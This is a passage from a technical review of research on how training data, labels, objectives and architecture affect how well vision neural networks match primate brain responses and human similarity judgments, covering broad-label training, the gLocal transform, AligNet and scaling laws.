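| VGG-16 | **42.7%** / 40.2% | 45.2% / **50.0%** | 60.3% / **64.6%** |
| ResNet-50 | 45.0% / **46.5%** | 44.8% / **50.0%** | 63.9% / **91.9%** |
| Inception v3 | **45.9%** / 36.1% | **49.6%** / 35.8% | 70.4% / **82.3%** |

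The twelve comparisons split evenly between EcoSet and ImageNet, although the paper concludes that EcoSet is worse in most settings. EcoSet was better in every comparison using AlexNet, which Mehrer and colleagues had also used, and ImageNet was better in every comparison using ResNet-50. So the effect of the training images can depend on the architecture, or on other details of how each network was trained.

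Much of ResNet-50's 28-point lead probably comes from the choice of test pictures. These triplets use pictures from ImageNet, and the boundary triplets use ImageNet's own categories, so a network trained on ImageNet has already learned exactly those boundaries. The paper attributes the lead to ImageNet's larger number of categories. That may contribute, but EcoSet kept its advantage over ImageNet in Mehrer and colleagues' experiment when both datasets had 565 categories.

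Mehrer and colleagues' test pictures may have favoured EcoSet in turn. Of their 92 object pictures, 24 show human faces and bodies, and EcoSet has categories for people. This can't explain all of their results, because only eight of the 1,200 scenes contained people. Which dataset works better can depend on the test pictures, even with a single architecture. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) used VGG-16 and found that ImageNet training predicted similarity judgments better for furniture and vehicles, but not for every category.

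The difference between the datasets may also be too small to show up in every test. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared two AlexNets, one trained on each dataset, using pictures that included objects shaped like animals. The networks' similarity tables looked very much alike.

### Amount, variety and resemblance to human experience

"Better data" can mean more images, more varied images, or images closer to what people see. These often go together but can have different effects.

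*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that the match between ResNet-50s and the ventral stream rose with the number of training images, then levelled off at around one million, for every training task tested. ImageNet and EcoSet are both slightly above that size, which may be one reason similar collections give similar results. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) examines the effect of dataset size across many architectures.

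In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), vision transformers trained more times on the same images were less consistent with people's judgments of how distorted a picture looks. The effect was strongest in the larger networks.

Training images that lack variety can weaken the match with human vision even when they seem well suited to the test. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, predicted responses in the fusiform face area. An AlexNet trained to recognise 3,372 people reached a correlation of 0.32. Another AlexNet, trained on ImageNet without labels, reached 0.58 when the researchers used only its units that respond most to faces.

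A region that responds selectively to faces also has to respond weakly to everything else, and a network trained only on faces doesn't learn that distinction. The two networks also had different objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of variety. But labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because an AlexNet trained with ImageNet's labels gave similar results to the one trained without them. Adding variety to an already varied dataset seems to matter less, since Konkle and Alvarez's mixtures did not do much better than ImageNet alone.

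EcoSet's categories resemble human experience in that they reflect what people talk about, but its pictures are still mostly photographs from the web. Mehrer and colleagues note that these photographs don't resemble what an infant or adult sees in a day, and that choosing the categories from words in American subtitles favours Western culture.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, processed training images to imitate the development of human eyesight from birth to age 25. The images started out blurred, with weak colours and only strong contrasts visible, and gradually became clear. Together, the three changes raised a ResNet-50's shape bias (its preference for shape) from 0.34 to 0.85. The change in contrast had the largest effect, giving 0.73 on its own, while the change in sharpness alone gave only 0.41.

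The order of the images also mattered, as the network showed less preference for shape when Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development. Their developmental training increased the preference for shape in eight other architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), similar changes to colour and sharpness in videos of objects made self-supervised networks more robust to damaged images. Both results concern behaviour, and a stronger preference for shape doesn't guarantee a better match to the brain.

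Training on what children see comes closest to real experience. Konkle and Alvarez tested a network trained on video from cameras worn on babies' heads, and it didn't match brain responses to inanimate objects any better. Such footage has drawbacks as training data because it is often blurred and repeatedly shows the same few places.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, replaced a network's usual training data with 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children between about five months and five years old. For V-JEPA2, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, the encoding score in higher visual areas fell by an average of 10.4%. The score fell by 3.4% in V1 and by 16.2% in the highest part of the ventral stream.

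Their own network lost much less, 2.1% with 170 million parameters and 1.5% with one billion. It receives one complete video frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The two methods are usually trained on different data, so the objective may not account for the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that how much a network loses when trained on a child's limited view of the world depends partly on its training objective.

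## Experiments that change the training objective

Training a network to learn different distinctions from the same images can greatly improve its match with human similarity judgments. Its match with the brain changes less, by an amount that depends on the measure. Konkle and Alvarez removed the labels, which made little difference to the match with visual cortex. Mehta and Bonner kept labels but made them much broader, and other researchers have trained networks directly on human judgments.

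### Turning 1,000 categories into eight

Standard ImageNet training requires a network to distinguish 1,000 categories, and contrastive training requires it to distinguish individual images. Mehta and Bonner see little evidence that the brain gets such detailed feedback while learning to see. Children can distinguish broad groups, such as animate and inanimate things, well before they can tell one breed of dog from another. Mehta and Bonner therefore tested whether learning broad distinctions is enough to produce a human-like representation.

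Researchers created broad labels by running ImageNet's photographs through a pretrained network such as CLIP and recording a list of activations for each photograph. They then found the first principal component, which is the direction in which these lists vary most, and split the photographs at the median along it to form two classes. The second principal component is the direction of greatest remaining variation, at right angles to the first. Splitting the photographs at its median too gives four classes, and $n$ such splits give $2^n$ classes.

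If $b_j$ is 1 for a photograph above the median on component $j$ and 0 otherwise, the photograph's class number is

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} 2^{\,n-j}\, b_j$$

Three splits give eight classes, numbered 0 to 7. A photograph above the median on the first component, below it on the second and above it on the third belongs to class $4 + 0 + 1 = 5$.

Some of the splits are easy to interpret. In CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other. In AlexNet, the first component runs from colourful natural scenes to manufactured objects with little colour. Each split divides the photographs in half, but combining the splits produces classes of different sizes, which in CLIP's eight classes range from 94,073 to 221,129 photographs.

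Mehta and Bonner used the pretrained network only to supply labels. They trained new networks on these labels from random starting weights, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes, and trained others on the usual 1,000 categories. Most of these networks resemble AlexNet, with five convolutional layers followed by two layers that combine information from the whole image. The photographs and training recipe stayed the same, and only the output layer changed size to fit the number of classes. Eight classes provide at most three bits of information per image (the answers to three yes-or-no questions), compared with about ten bits for 1,000 categories.

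### The match with visual cortex

The researchers used RSA without fitting to compare the networks with fMRI responses to the 907 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen, and with recordings from two monkeys viewing 5,000 pictures of objects. In the high-level visual cortex of both species, networks trained with as few as eight classes matched the brain responses at least as well as the network trained on 1,000 categories, and some of the improvements were statistically significant. In early visual cortex, training made little difference, and the untrained network matched the monkeys' V1 best.

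Differences in how well the networks learned their tasks don't explain these results. Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew and varied with the network that supplied the labels, but the match with the brain didn't follow either pattern.

Mehta and Bonner tested whether broad labels merely remove fine detail that the brain data don't reflect. They reduced the representations of a 16-class network and a 1,000-class network to their first few principal components. If the broad labels had only removed detail, the two reduced representations should have matched the brain about equally well. But the 16-class network matched it better whenever they kept three or more components, so the broad labels had changed how the network organised the images.

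### The match with similarity judgments

On similarity judgments, the networks trained with broad labels were clearly better than the 1,000-class network. When the labels came from CLIP, every broad-label network beat all three copies of the 1,000-class network. The eight-class network also scored higher than all ten pretrained networks in the comparison, including two versions of CLIP and Meta's DINOv3, which were trained on far more images. The researchers did not test whether this lead was statistically significant.

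Mehta and Bonner compared unweighted representations, but CLIP stood out in Muttenthaler and colleagues' survey only after a linear probe, so beating CLIP on this measure is less impressive. The pretrained networks also differ from the eight-class network in architecture, data and training procedure, so this part of the study is not a controlled comparison.

The test may favour broad labels too. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* points out that the THINGS judgments come from randomly chosen triplets, so they mostly reflect broad categories. A random triplet might contain a gorilla, an engine and a stick of asparagus, but it seldom contains three kinds of ape. A network that sorts pictures into a few broad groups can therefore capture most of what the judgments measure, even if it represents the differences within each group badly.

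Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network scored higher than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the 1,854 objects. It also scored higher on average in all ten groups they examined, with the largest gain for living things and the smallest for body parts and clothing. However, each object's score depends on its similarity to all the other objects, most of which belong to other groups. The score for gorillas could rise because the network treats them as less similar to engines, even if it is no better at relating gorillas to chimpanzees. Mehta and Bonner say that recognising specific kinds of object must require further learning.

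Label smoothing, which was associated with lower raw odd-one-out accuracy in the survey, may also have held the 1,000-class network back. All the AlexNet-style networks were trained with the same label smoothing, but it may do less harm with eight broad classes, where similar things such as a cat and a lynx will often share a label anyway. Training a 1,000-class network without smoothing would show how much of the gap this explains.

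Training with broad labels can also work with surprisingly few images. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on ten photographs from each ImageNet category, a total of 10,000, or about 1% of the training set. With broad labels from CLIP, these networks matched similarity judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million photographs. They also had only about a twentieth as much training, with 100 passes through 10,000 photographs compared with 20 passes through a million. But the labels depended on more than 10,000 images, because the researchers calculated the splits from the whole ImageNet collection, using a version of CLIP already trained on a vast set of captioned pictures. The finding concerns only similarity judgments, and each condition had a single network.

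### Where the information in the labels comes from

A label from CLIP can contain information that CLIP learned from its captions and its much larger set of images. Each label can convey at most three bits about its image, but this does not limit how much knowledge went into choosing the classes. An apparent effect of broad labels could therefore come from CLIP's training data.

Labels from AlexNet help test whether captions or extra photographs are needed, because AlexNet had learned only from ImageNet's photographs and categories. Networks trained on its broad classes also matched high-level visual cortex as well as networks trained on the 1,000 classes did, and they matched similarity judgments better. Neither captions nor extra photographs are therefore necessary. But AlexNet had itself learned the 1,000 categories, so fine distinctions had helped to shape the broad ones.

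Labels from DINOv3 remove that dependence because DINOv3 learned without categories or captions. They gave similar results, except that the networks trained with two and four classes were not significantly better than the 1,000-class network on similarity judgments. But DINOv3 was trained on many more images than AlexNet, so neither source of labels rules out both extra images and fine labels as explanations.

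Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand, without a pretrained vision network, by combining three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold in a hand or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories to one of the eight classes, and the researchers corrected its answers. A network trained on these classes scored as high as the 1,000-class network on the human ventral stream and higher on similarity judgments. On both tests, it scored slightly lower than the network trained on eight classes from CLIP.

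The handmade labels are the strongest evidence that broad classes can help without CLIP, because they add no information about individual photographs beyond the original ImageNet categories. Every photograph in a category gets the same label. The labels do add human knowledge about which categories belong together. The researchers chose these three distinctions because earlier studies had found that they help to organise the human visual system.

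Training on a small number of classes doesn't by itself produce a good match to human vision. Classes made by splitting the photographs by the principal components of their raw pixels reflected brightness, colour and rough layout. Networks trained on these classes matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

Results with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, also show that the choice of classes matters. Mehta and Bonner replaced each ImageNet category with a more general noun, which gave between 2 and 57 classes. The networks matched people and the brain better as the number of classes grew, but they beat 1,000-category training on similarity judgments only with 10 or more classes, and in the ventral stream only with 57. So eight classes are not always enough, and grouping the categories well matters more than having few classes.

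Regrouping the labels into the handmade classes can by itself improve the match with similarity judgments. This fits Mehrer and colleagues' suggestion that EcoSet's broader labels might explain part of its advantage, although their experiment changed the photographs along with the labels.

### What reweighting the activations changes

The advantage of broad labels in the brain comparison depends on the measure. When Mehta and Bonner repeated the human analysis with encoding scores, networks with eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network in the ventral stream, and networks with 32 classes matched it.

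Broad labels are therefore nearly sufficient on both measures, but they are better than fine labels only on RSA. The 1,000-class network seems to contain the information needed to predict the voxels, and broad labels make some of this information more prominent. The network trained on broad labels reaches the same encoding score with few classes, which shows that a network doesn't have to learn 1,000 categories to acquire these features.

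Mehta and Bonner report no comparable check for the similarity judgments, where broad labels had the larger advantage. In the survey of pretrained networks, a linear probe greatly reduced the differences between most methods of learning ImageNet's labels, and it might do the same here. Comparing the eight-class and 1,000-class networks with a linear probe would show whether broad labels teach a network something new about similarity or only change the weight of what it already represents.

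### Gains within one architecture

Mehta and Bonner repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, using labels from CLIP. In all three, networks trained on broad labels matched the ventral stream and similarity judgments at least as well as networks trained on 1,000 categories. They trained only one network per condition, so random starting weights could explain small differences. But the effect is unlikely to depend on something peculiar to AlexNet, because the other three designs showed the same pattern.

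If a fixed architecture's score rises after a change of objective, its earlier score can't have been the limit of what that architecture can represent. If the images and recipe stayed the same, the change of objective was enough to raise the score. This does not show that architecture has little effect, as these invented RSA scores for two architectures illustrate.

| | 1,000 categories | Eight classes |
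|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Architecture B | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Broad labels add 0.10 in both architectures. The choice of architecture makes a larger difference, 0.15, which can be seen only by comparing the rows.

Comparing the effect of labels with the effect of architecture requires training every architecture equally well. Mehta and Bonner trained each of their architectures with each number of classes, but their training recipes differed between architectures, as described earlier. Their results are therefore good evidence about the effect of labels within each architecture, but poor evidence about which architecture is best or how much architecture matters.

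The size of a gain also depends on which objectives researchers compare. The objective looks very important when they replace 1,000 sensible categories with groups based on pixels, and less important when they use 57 general nouns instead.

A gain also does not show that the brain learns in the same way. Mehta and Bonner mention several pathways that could bring information about broad categories to visual cortex, including connections from the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the thalamus. The networks show that such a signal could be enough to produce some brain-like features. Finding out whether children's brains use one would take evidence from children.

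### Adding human judgments without losing detail

Researchers can also make agreement with people part of the objective. The linear probe is a simple way to do this, but human choices about random triplets contain little information about fine distinctions, so the fitted weights can damage those distinctions.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* measures this damage using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a CLIP vision transformer. The researchers checked whether each photograph's most similar other photograph stayed the same after the transformation. With an ordinary probe, it did for only 12.2% of the photographs.

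Their solution, the gLocal transform, aims to change the global structure of a representation (how broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles relate to each other) while preserving its local structure (which individual images are close neighbours). It multiplies each activation list by a table $W$ and adds a fixed list $b$. Fitting looks for the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{local}} + \lambda \lVert W - cI \rVert^2$$

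The first term, $L_{\text{global}}$, is the linear probe's penalty for predicting people's choices badly. The third term penalizes any change $W$ makes to the activations other than scaling them all by the same amount. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries.

The second term protects the neighbours. For each image $i$, the researchers turn its similarities to all the other images into probabilities, so that its closest neighbours get the highest values. With $p_{ij}$ for the probabilities before the transformation, $q_{ij}$ for those after it and $m$ for the number of images,

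$$L_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

If two photographs of oak trees were close neighbours, $p_{ij}$ is large for that pair, and moving them apart raises the penalty. Moving an oak and a bicycle further apart barely raises it if they were already far apart, because $p_{ij}$ is then close to zero. The setting $\alpha$ controls the balance between matching human judgements and preserving neighbours.

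With the gLocal transform, 76.3% of the photographs kept their closest neighbour. Almost all of the improvement in the match with people remained, as the table shows for two CLIP networks trained on the same captioned images. The classification score is the average accuracy on six tests in which a simple classifier learns from five pictures per class.

| Network and test | Original | Ordinary probe | gLocal |
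|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, odd-one-out accuracy | 52.78% | 59.92% | 59.89% |
| ViT-L/14, odd-one-out accuracy | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50, classification | 53.05% | 41.20% | 55.01% |
| ViT-L/14, classification | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

The ordinary probe improved agreement with people but made both networks much worse at classification, whereas the gLocal transform improved both agreement and classification. The gains in agreement extended to three other sets of human similarity judgments not used for fitting. On these, the transformer's RSA correlations rose from 0.26–0.36 to 0.64–0.73.

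The researchers also fitted the transform to false judgments, in which the odd one out was always an object that people had not chosen. This either left the representations unchanged or made classification considerably worse, so the benefit came from the content of the human judgments and not just from the extra fitting.

The table also shows that the ResNet-50 was 6.1 points ahead of the transformer in odd-one-out accuracy before the transformation, and that the two were within 0.2 points of each other afterwards. The original gap could reflect size as well as architecture, since the networks differ in both, but a linear transformation was enough to remove it. As with the linear probe, equal scores after fitting are weaker evidence than equal scores before it.

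The transform worked less well for networks trained only on ImageNet. It improved their classification on two test sets with broad categories but had almost no effect on the others. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* suggests that a transformation can only rearrange concepts that a network already represents, and that ImageNet training may not provide all the concepts people use. If so, the training data limit what a small change to the objective can achieve.

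### AligNet and its artificial judgments

AligNet, the method in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, goes further by adjusting all of a network's weights. This requires far more judgments about far more images than people have provided. (Other researchers have fine-tuned networks on brain recordings, which are even harder to collect.) AligNet therefore uses one network, the teacher, to generate artificial judgments for training other networks, the students. The process has four steps.

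First, the researchers make the teacher more human-like. They start with the image-text network SigLIP and fit a linear transformation of its activations to the THINGS judgments. For each triplet, the target is not a single choice but the probability that people pick each of the three objects, as estimated by VICE, the model of human choices described earlier. The teacher therefore also learns how much people agree on each triplet. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling that the researchers put at 66.67%.

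Second, they sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's transformed representations. They then generate 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, so that a triplet usually contains two related pictures. Triplets drawn at random would nearly always show three unrelated things.

Third, the teacher gives each triplet three probabilities, one for each pair that could be the most similar.

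Fourth, the students learn to reproduce these probabilities. With $p$ for the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ for the student's, training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

averaged over triplets. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The sum is then $0.39 - 0.08 - 0.11 = 0.20$, and it would be zero if the student agreed exactly. Copying full probabilities is called distillation. A further penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values, so that it doesn't forget what it had learned.

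Some of the student models had learned ImageNet's labels. DINOv1 and DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from matching images with captions, and CapPa from writing captions. The preprint of *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that their odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS ranged from 34.87% to 51.21% before AligNet and from 60.45% to 62.54% afterwards, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst students from about 16 percentage points to about two.

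The students all ended up with similar scores because they learned from the same teacher, so the similarity doesn't mean that their original training was unimportant. Tests with new judgments are more informative than scores on THINGS, because the teacher had been fitted to THINGS judgments and its students should score high on them if the method worked at all.

For this purpose, the researchers collected the Levels dataset, which contains judgments from 473 people on the coarse, fine and boundary triplets also used to compare EcoSet with ImageNet. The table again shows how often networks made the same choice as most people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

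| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (three categories) | 36.1% (ViT-B, labels) to 57.4% (DINOv2) | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine (one category) | 46.0% (ViT-B, labels) to 62.9% (DINOv1) | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary (two categories) | 70.4% (CapPa) to 93.7% (ViT-L, labels) | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks improved most on the coarse triplets, where they had originally been weakest. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels already did very well on the boundary triplets, because those labels define the boundaries. Before AligNet, DINOv1 was the best on fine triplets and DINOv2 was the best on coarse ones, so the best training depends on whether the test concerns fine or broad distinctions.

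A network can score above the last column without being more human than people are. Each person's answers include individual quirks, which the majority answer averages out, so a network that reproduces typical answers can agree with the majority more often than a typical person does.

AligNet also strengthened the correlation between a network's uncertainty about a triplet and the time people took to answer it. The researchers measured uncertainty by how evenly the network spread its probabilities over the three pairs. For coarse triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. This is good evidence of a broader change, because response times were not used in the training.

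Training with AligNet also improved classification from a single example per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, across ten sets of images and several networks. Before this training, a vision transformer trained on labels represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, lizards were closer to other animals, which helps if a picture of a lizard has to serve as the one example of an animal.

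The cause of these gains is harder to identify. The teacher had learned from an enormous collection of captioned images, so a student trained only on ImageNet could have gained from that collection as well as from the human judgments. Mehta and Bonner's labels from CLIP raise the same problem. But SigLIP's original odd-one-out accuracy was only 44.24%, lower than the best student's score before AligNet, so copying SigLIP unchanged would be unlikely to bring every student above 60%. The researchers also compared AligNet with a version that lacked the human alignment. On triplets where the two disagreed, every participant chose AligNet's answer more often than the other version's.

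AligNet shows that a vision transformer's low score need not come from its architecture. On the coarse triplets, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels rose from 36.1% to at least 65.7% with no change to its architecture or size. In the survey of pretrained networks, the transformers trained on ImageNet labels had lower raw scores than all 16 convolutional networks in the architecture comparison. The AligNet result makes it more plausible that training caused those lower scores.

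AligNet provides no evidence about whether convolutional networks would gain as much, because every student model was a vision transformer. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* explains that this design was chosen because it is now the most common and earlier studies had found no significant effect of architecture. Citing AligNet as further support for that finding would therefore be circular. The closest thing to a test is the gLocal transform, which brought CLIP's ResNet-50 and its vision transformer to almost the same odd-one-out accuracy by transforming their activations, without retraining them.

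## Experiments that train many architectures on growing amounts of data

Architecture matters most when a network has learned from few images. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks of different designs on image sets of different sizes. With a thousand training images, some convolutional designs predicted brain responses clearly better than transformers, but the gap mostly closed as the training set grew. Researchers could easily miss this effect in surveys of pretrained networks, because nearly all the trained networks in those surveys had learned from a million images or more.

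### Training 600 networks from scratch

The networks came from six families: AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, CORnet-S and the vision transformer. CORnet-S is a recurrent convolutional network, so some of its layers process their own output again before passing it on. To study size separately from design, Gokce and Schrimpf also made 33 variants of ResNet-18, of which 22 differed in width and 11 in depth.

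The training sets were ImageNet and EcoSet, either whole or cut down to between 1 and 300 images per category. The smallest version of ImageNet had 1,000 photographs and the full version about 1.28 million.

Most of the networks shared a training recipe that included 100 passes through their training images. A network with one image per ImageNet category therefore processed 100,000 images, counting repeats, while a network with the full dataset processed about 128 million. The amount of data and the length of training increased together, so the experiments can't fully separate their effects. ConvNeXts and vision transformers used their original developers' recipes instead, which makes their scores harder to compare with the rest.

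The scores come from five tests in Brain-Score, a public collection. Four tests give encoding scores for macaque visual areas. The tests for V1 and V2 use recordings from 102 and 103 neurons, respectively, in response to texture images. Those for V4 and the inferotemporal cortex use recordings from 88 and 168 electrodes, respectively, in response to 2,560 other images. The fifth test fits a simple classifier to the network's activations and checks whether its behaviour matches that of primates by confusing the same objects. All five scores are fractions of the best possible score.

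### Brain scores level off and behaviour scores keep rising

Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the results with curves that relate a score $S$ to training compute $C$, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units of $10^{13}$:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

For $C = 10^4$, the term $C^{-0.16}$ is $10^{-0.64}$, or about 0.23, so the neural score is $0.48 - 0.55 \times 0.23 \approx 0.35$. The table gives both scores for two amounts of compute.

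| Training compute | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| $C = 10^4$ ($10^{17}$ operations) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $C = 10^8$ ($10^{21}$ operations) | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Limit of the curve | 0.48 | 1 |

Increasing compute 10,000-fold raises the neural score by 0.10 and the behavioural score by 0.34. The neural score approaches its limit faster: each tenfold increase in compute removes about 31% of the remaining distance, compared with 13% for the behavioural score. But the neural score's limit is less than half the highest score possible on the brain data.

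The behavioural limit of 1 is an extrapolation far beyond anything tested. On this curve, a score of 0.9 would require a $C$ of about $10^{19}$, more than a hundred billion times the larger value in the table. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they studied. The neural plateau has more support, because 94 pretrained networks from other sources, including CLIP and DINOv2, did not rise much above it, although extensive pretraining did improve their behavioural scores.

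The behavioural score closely follows classification accuracy, whereas in Muttenthaler and colleagues' survey, odd-one-out accuracy was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy. These findings are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A network that classifies objects better will tend to make more of the confusions that are hard to avoid and fewer of the ones that only a poor classifier makes. Picking the odd one out of three objects doesn't depend on naming them correctly.

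More compute improved the networks' match to V1 the least. The improvement was progressively larger for V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, and largest for behaviour. Comparing networks on V1 alone will therefore tend to understate how much training matters.

### Which architectures lead with little data

ResNets and EfficientNets already predict brain responses fairly well before any training, and their scores rise steadily with more images. ConvNeXts and vision transformers start lower and improve slowly at first. Gokce and Schrimpf had to add a parameter to the curves for these two families to capture this slow start. CORnet-S did best with few images, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew. With the full datasets, the families had similar scores.

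Gokce and Schrimpf explain the early differences by inductive bias, the assumptions about images built into a network's architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits photographs because features such as edges can appear anywhere. A vision transformer has to learn much of this from examples, which it can do with a million images but not with a thousand.

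ConvNeXt complicates this explanation because it is a convolutional network but starts as slowly as the transformers. This may be because its designers borrowed several features from transformers. The training recipe may also be a reason. ConvNeXts and vision transformers were the only two families that did not use the common recipe, and a recipe developed for a large dataset may work badly with a thousand images. But the recipe can't be the whole explanation, because ResNets and EfficientNets were ahead before training began.

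The training objective also affects how long the gap between architectures lasts. A small vision transformer needed many more training steps to reach a given score when it learned from labels than when it used SimCLR or DINO, which don't need labels. For a ResNet-50, the objective made little difference. All the combinations eventually reached about the same level. Comparing the two designs halfway through training would show a sizeable architecture effect with labels and a smaller one with DINO.

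### More images or more parameters

To compare the benefits of data and size, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a formula to the shortfall $L = 1 - S$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of images the network processes during training. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it processes more images. $E$ is the shortfall that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are fitted constants.

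According to this formula, the best way to spend a larger compute budget $C$ is to increase the number of images in proportion to $C^{0.7}$ and the number of parameters in proportion to $C^{0.3}$. With ten times the compute, that means about five times as many images ($10^{0.7}$) and twice as many parameters ($10^{0.3}$).

The curves' predicted limits are also slightly higher for adding images (0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet) than for enlarging networks trained on the full datasets (0.44). The gains from size level off sooner, which is stronger evidence for the importance of data. Larger members of a family also needed many more images to reach the same score as smaller ones. Size still helps when images are plentiful, as in Raugel and colleagues' comparison of DINOv3 networks, but the gain there was also small.

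The benefit of more images depends on what they show. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNet-18s on several other collections:

- A cleaned-up version of ImageNet-21K, with about 11 million images, gave scores close to what the ImageNet and EcoSet curves predict.
- Places365, with about 1.8 million pictures of scenes, gave lower scores than the curves predict for that number of images.
- A set of 1.2 million handwritten digits hardly improved the scores at all.

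The digit result is unsurprising because a million digits contain far less variety than a million photographs. The Places365 result is more informative because Konkle and Alvarez found that training on scenes instead of ImageNet made little difference to the match with human fMRI data. The two experiments used different species, test pictures and objectives, so both results could be correct.

### The same networks on eight brain datasets

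The curves are based on macaque recordings from a few hundred neurons and electrodes. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) therefore tested the same networks on eight datasets in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They kept the macaque recordings and added the monkey dataset TVSD, the Natural Scenes Dataset, and fMRI, MEG and EEG recordings of people looking at THINGS photographs. EEG measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

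Encoding scores rose with training compute and then levelled off for every kind of recording. The researchers fitted the curves only to their own networks, but the scores of pretrained networks from other sources also followed them. Adding images again helped more than adding parameters.

The results for architecture were also similar. After very little training, CORnet-S scored well and vision transformers were far behind, but the transformers could overtake it once they had learned from enough images. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data. These datasets include human recordings, so the convergence is not limited to a few monkeys.

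The height of the plateau depends partly on the brain data, though. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the linear map to more pairs of images and brain responses, scores kept rising, and the added pairs had a larger effect than either more training or fine-tuning. For four of the eight datasets, the fitted curves would reach a perfect score with unlimited pairs. That is another long extrapolation, but it suggests that a network may score low because the researchers had too few recordings to find the right weights, not because the network lacks the information.

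### Fine-tuning on brain recordings

If more photographs no longer help, training on brain recordings might. Gokce and colleagues took networks that had already learned to classify images, fitted a linear map from their activations to brain responses, and froze the map. They then adjusted the network's own weights to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{img}} L_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{neural}} L_{\text{neural}}$$

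where $L_{\text{neural}}$ is the squared error in predicting the brain responses, $L_{\text{img}}$ is the usual penalty for misclassifying ImageNet pictures, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. Training alternated between brain data and photographs so that the network wouldn't forget how to classify.

The gains were consistent but small. The average score of a small vision transformer, ViT-S, rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The score of the largest version in the experiment, ViT-L, rose from 0.539 to 0.547. More recordings gave larger gains, with no sign of levelling off, and recordings from later visual areas helped more than recordings from early ones. One of the EEG datasets, which is very noisy, slightly lowered the scores instead.

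Fine-tuning on one dataset usually improved predictions on the others, even when the type of recording differed. For example, fine-tuning on fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset improved predictions of one EEG dataset more than predictions of the THINGS fMRI data. The network had evidently learned something general about visual responses, beyond what was specific to one scanner or group of participants.

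Architecture affected the results even though all the networks had finished their ordinary training. ViT-S gained more than ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S on nearly every dataset, and the two convolutional networks often gained nothing or got slightly worse. Gokce and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt more easily because their architecture constrains them less. If so, this looser constraint hurts transformers when they train on only a thousand photographs but helps them later.

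ConvNeXt resembles a transformer when training data are scarce and a ResNet when the training data are brain recordings, so a single scale from strong to weak inductive bias can't describe all three designs. The training recipe may again be part of the reason, since ViT-S was the standard network for these experiments and the settings may suit it better than the others. All these differences are tiny compared with the effect of ordinary training.

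### Networks that have not learned anything

A network trained on no data has random weights, so any similarity to the brain must come from its architecture and from how its designers chose those weights.

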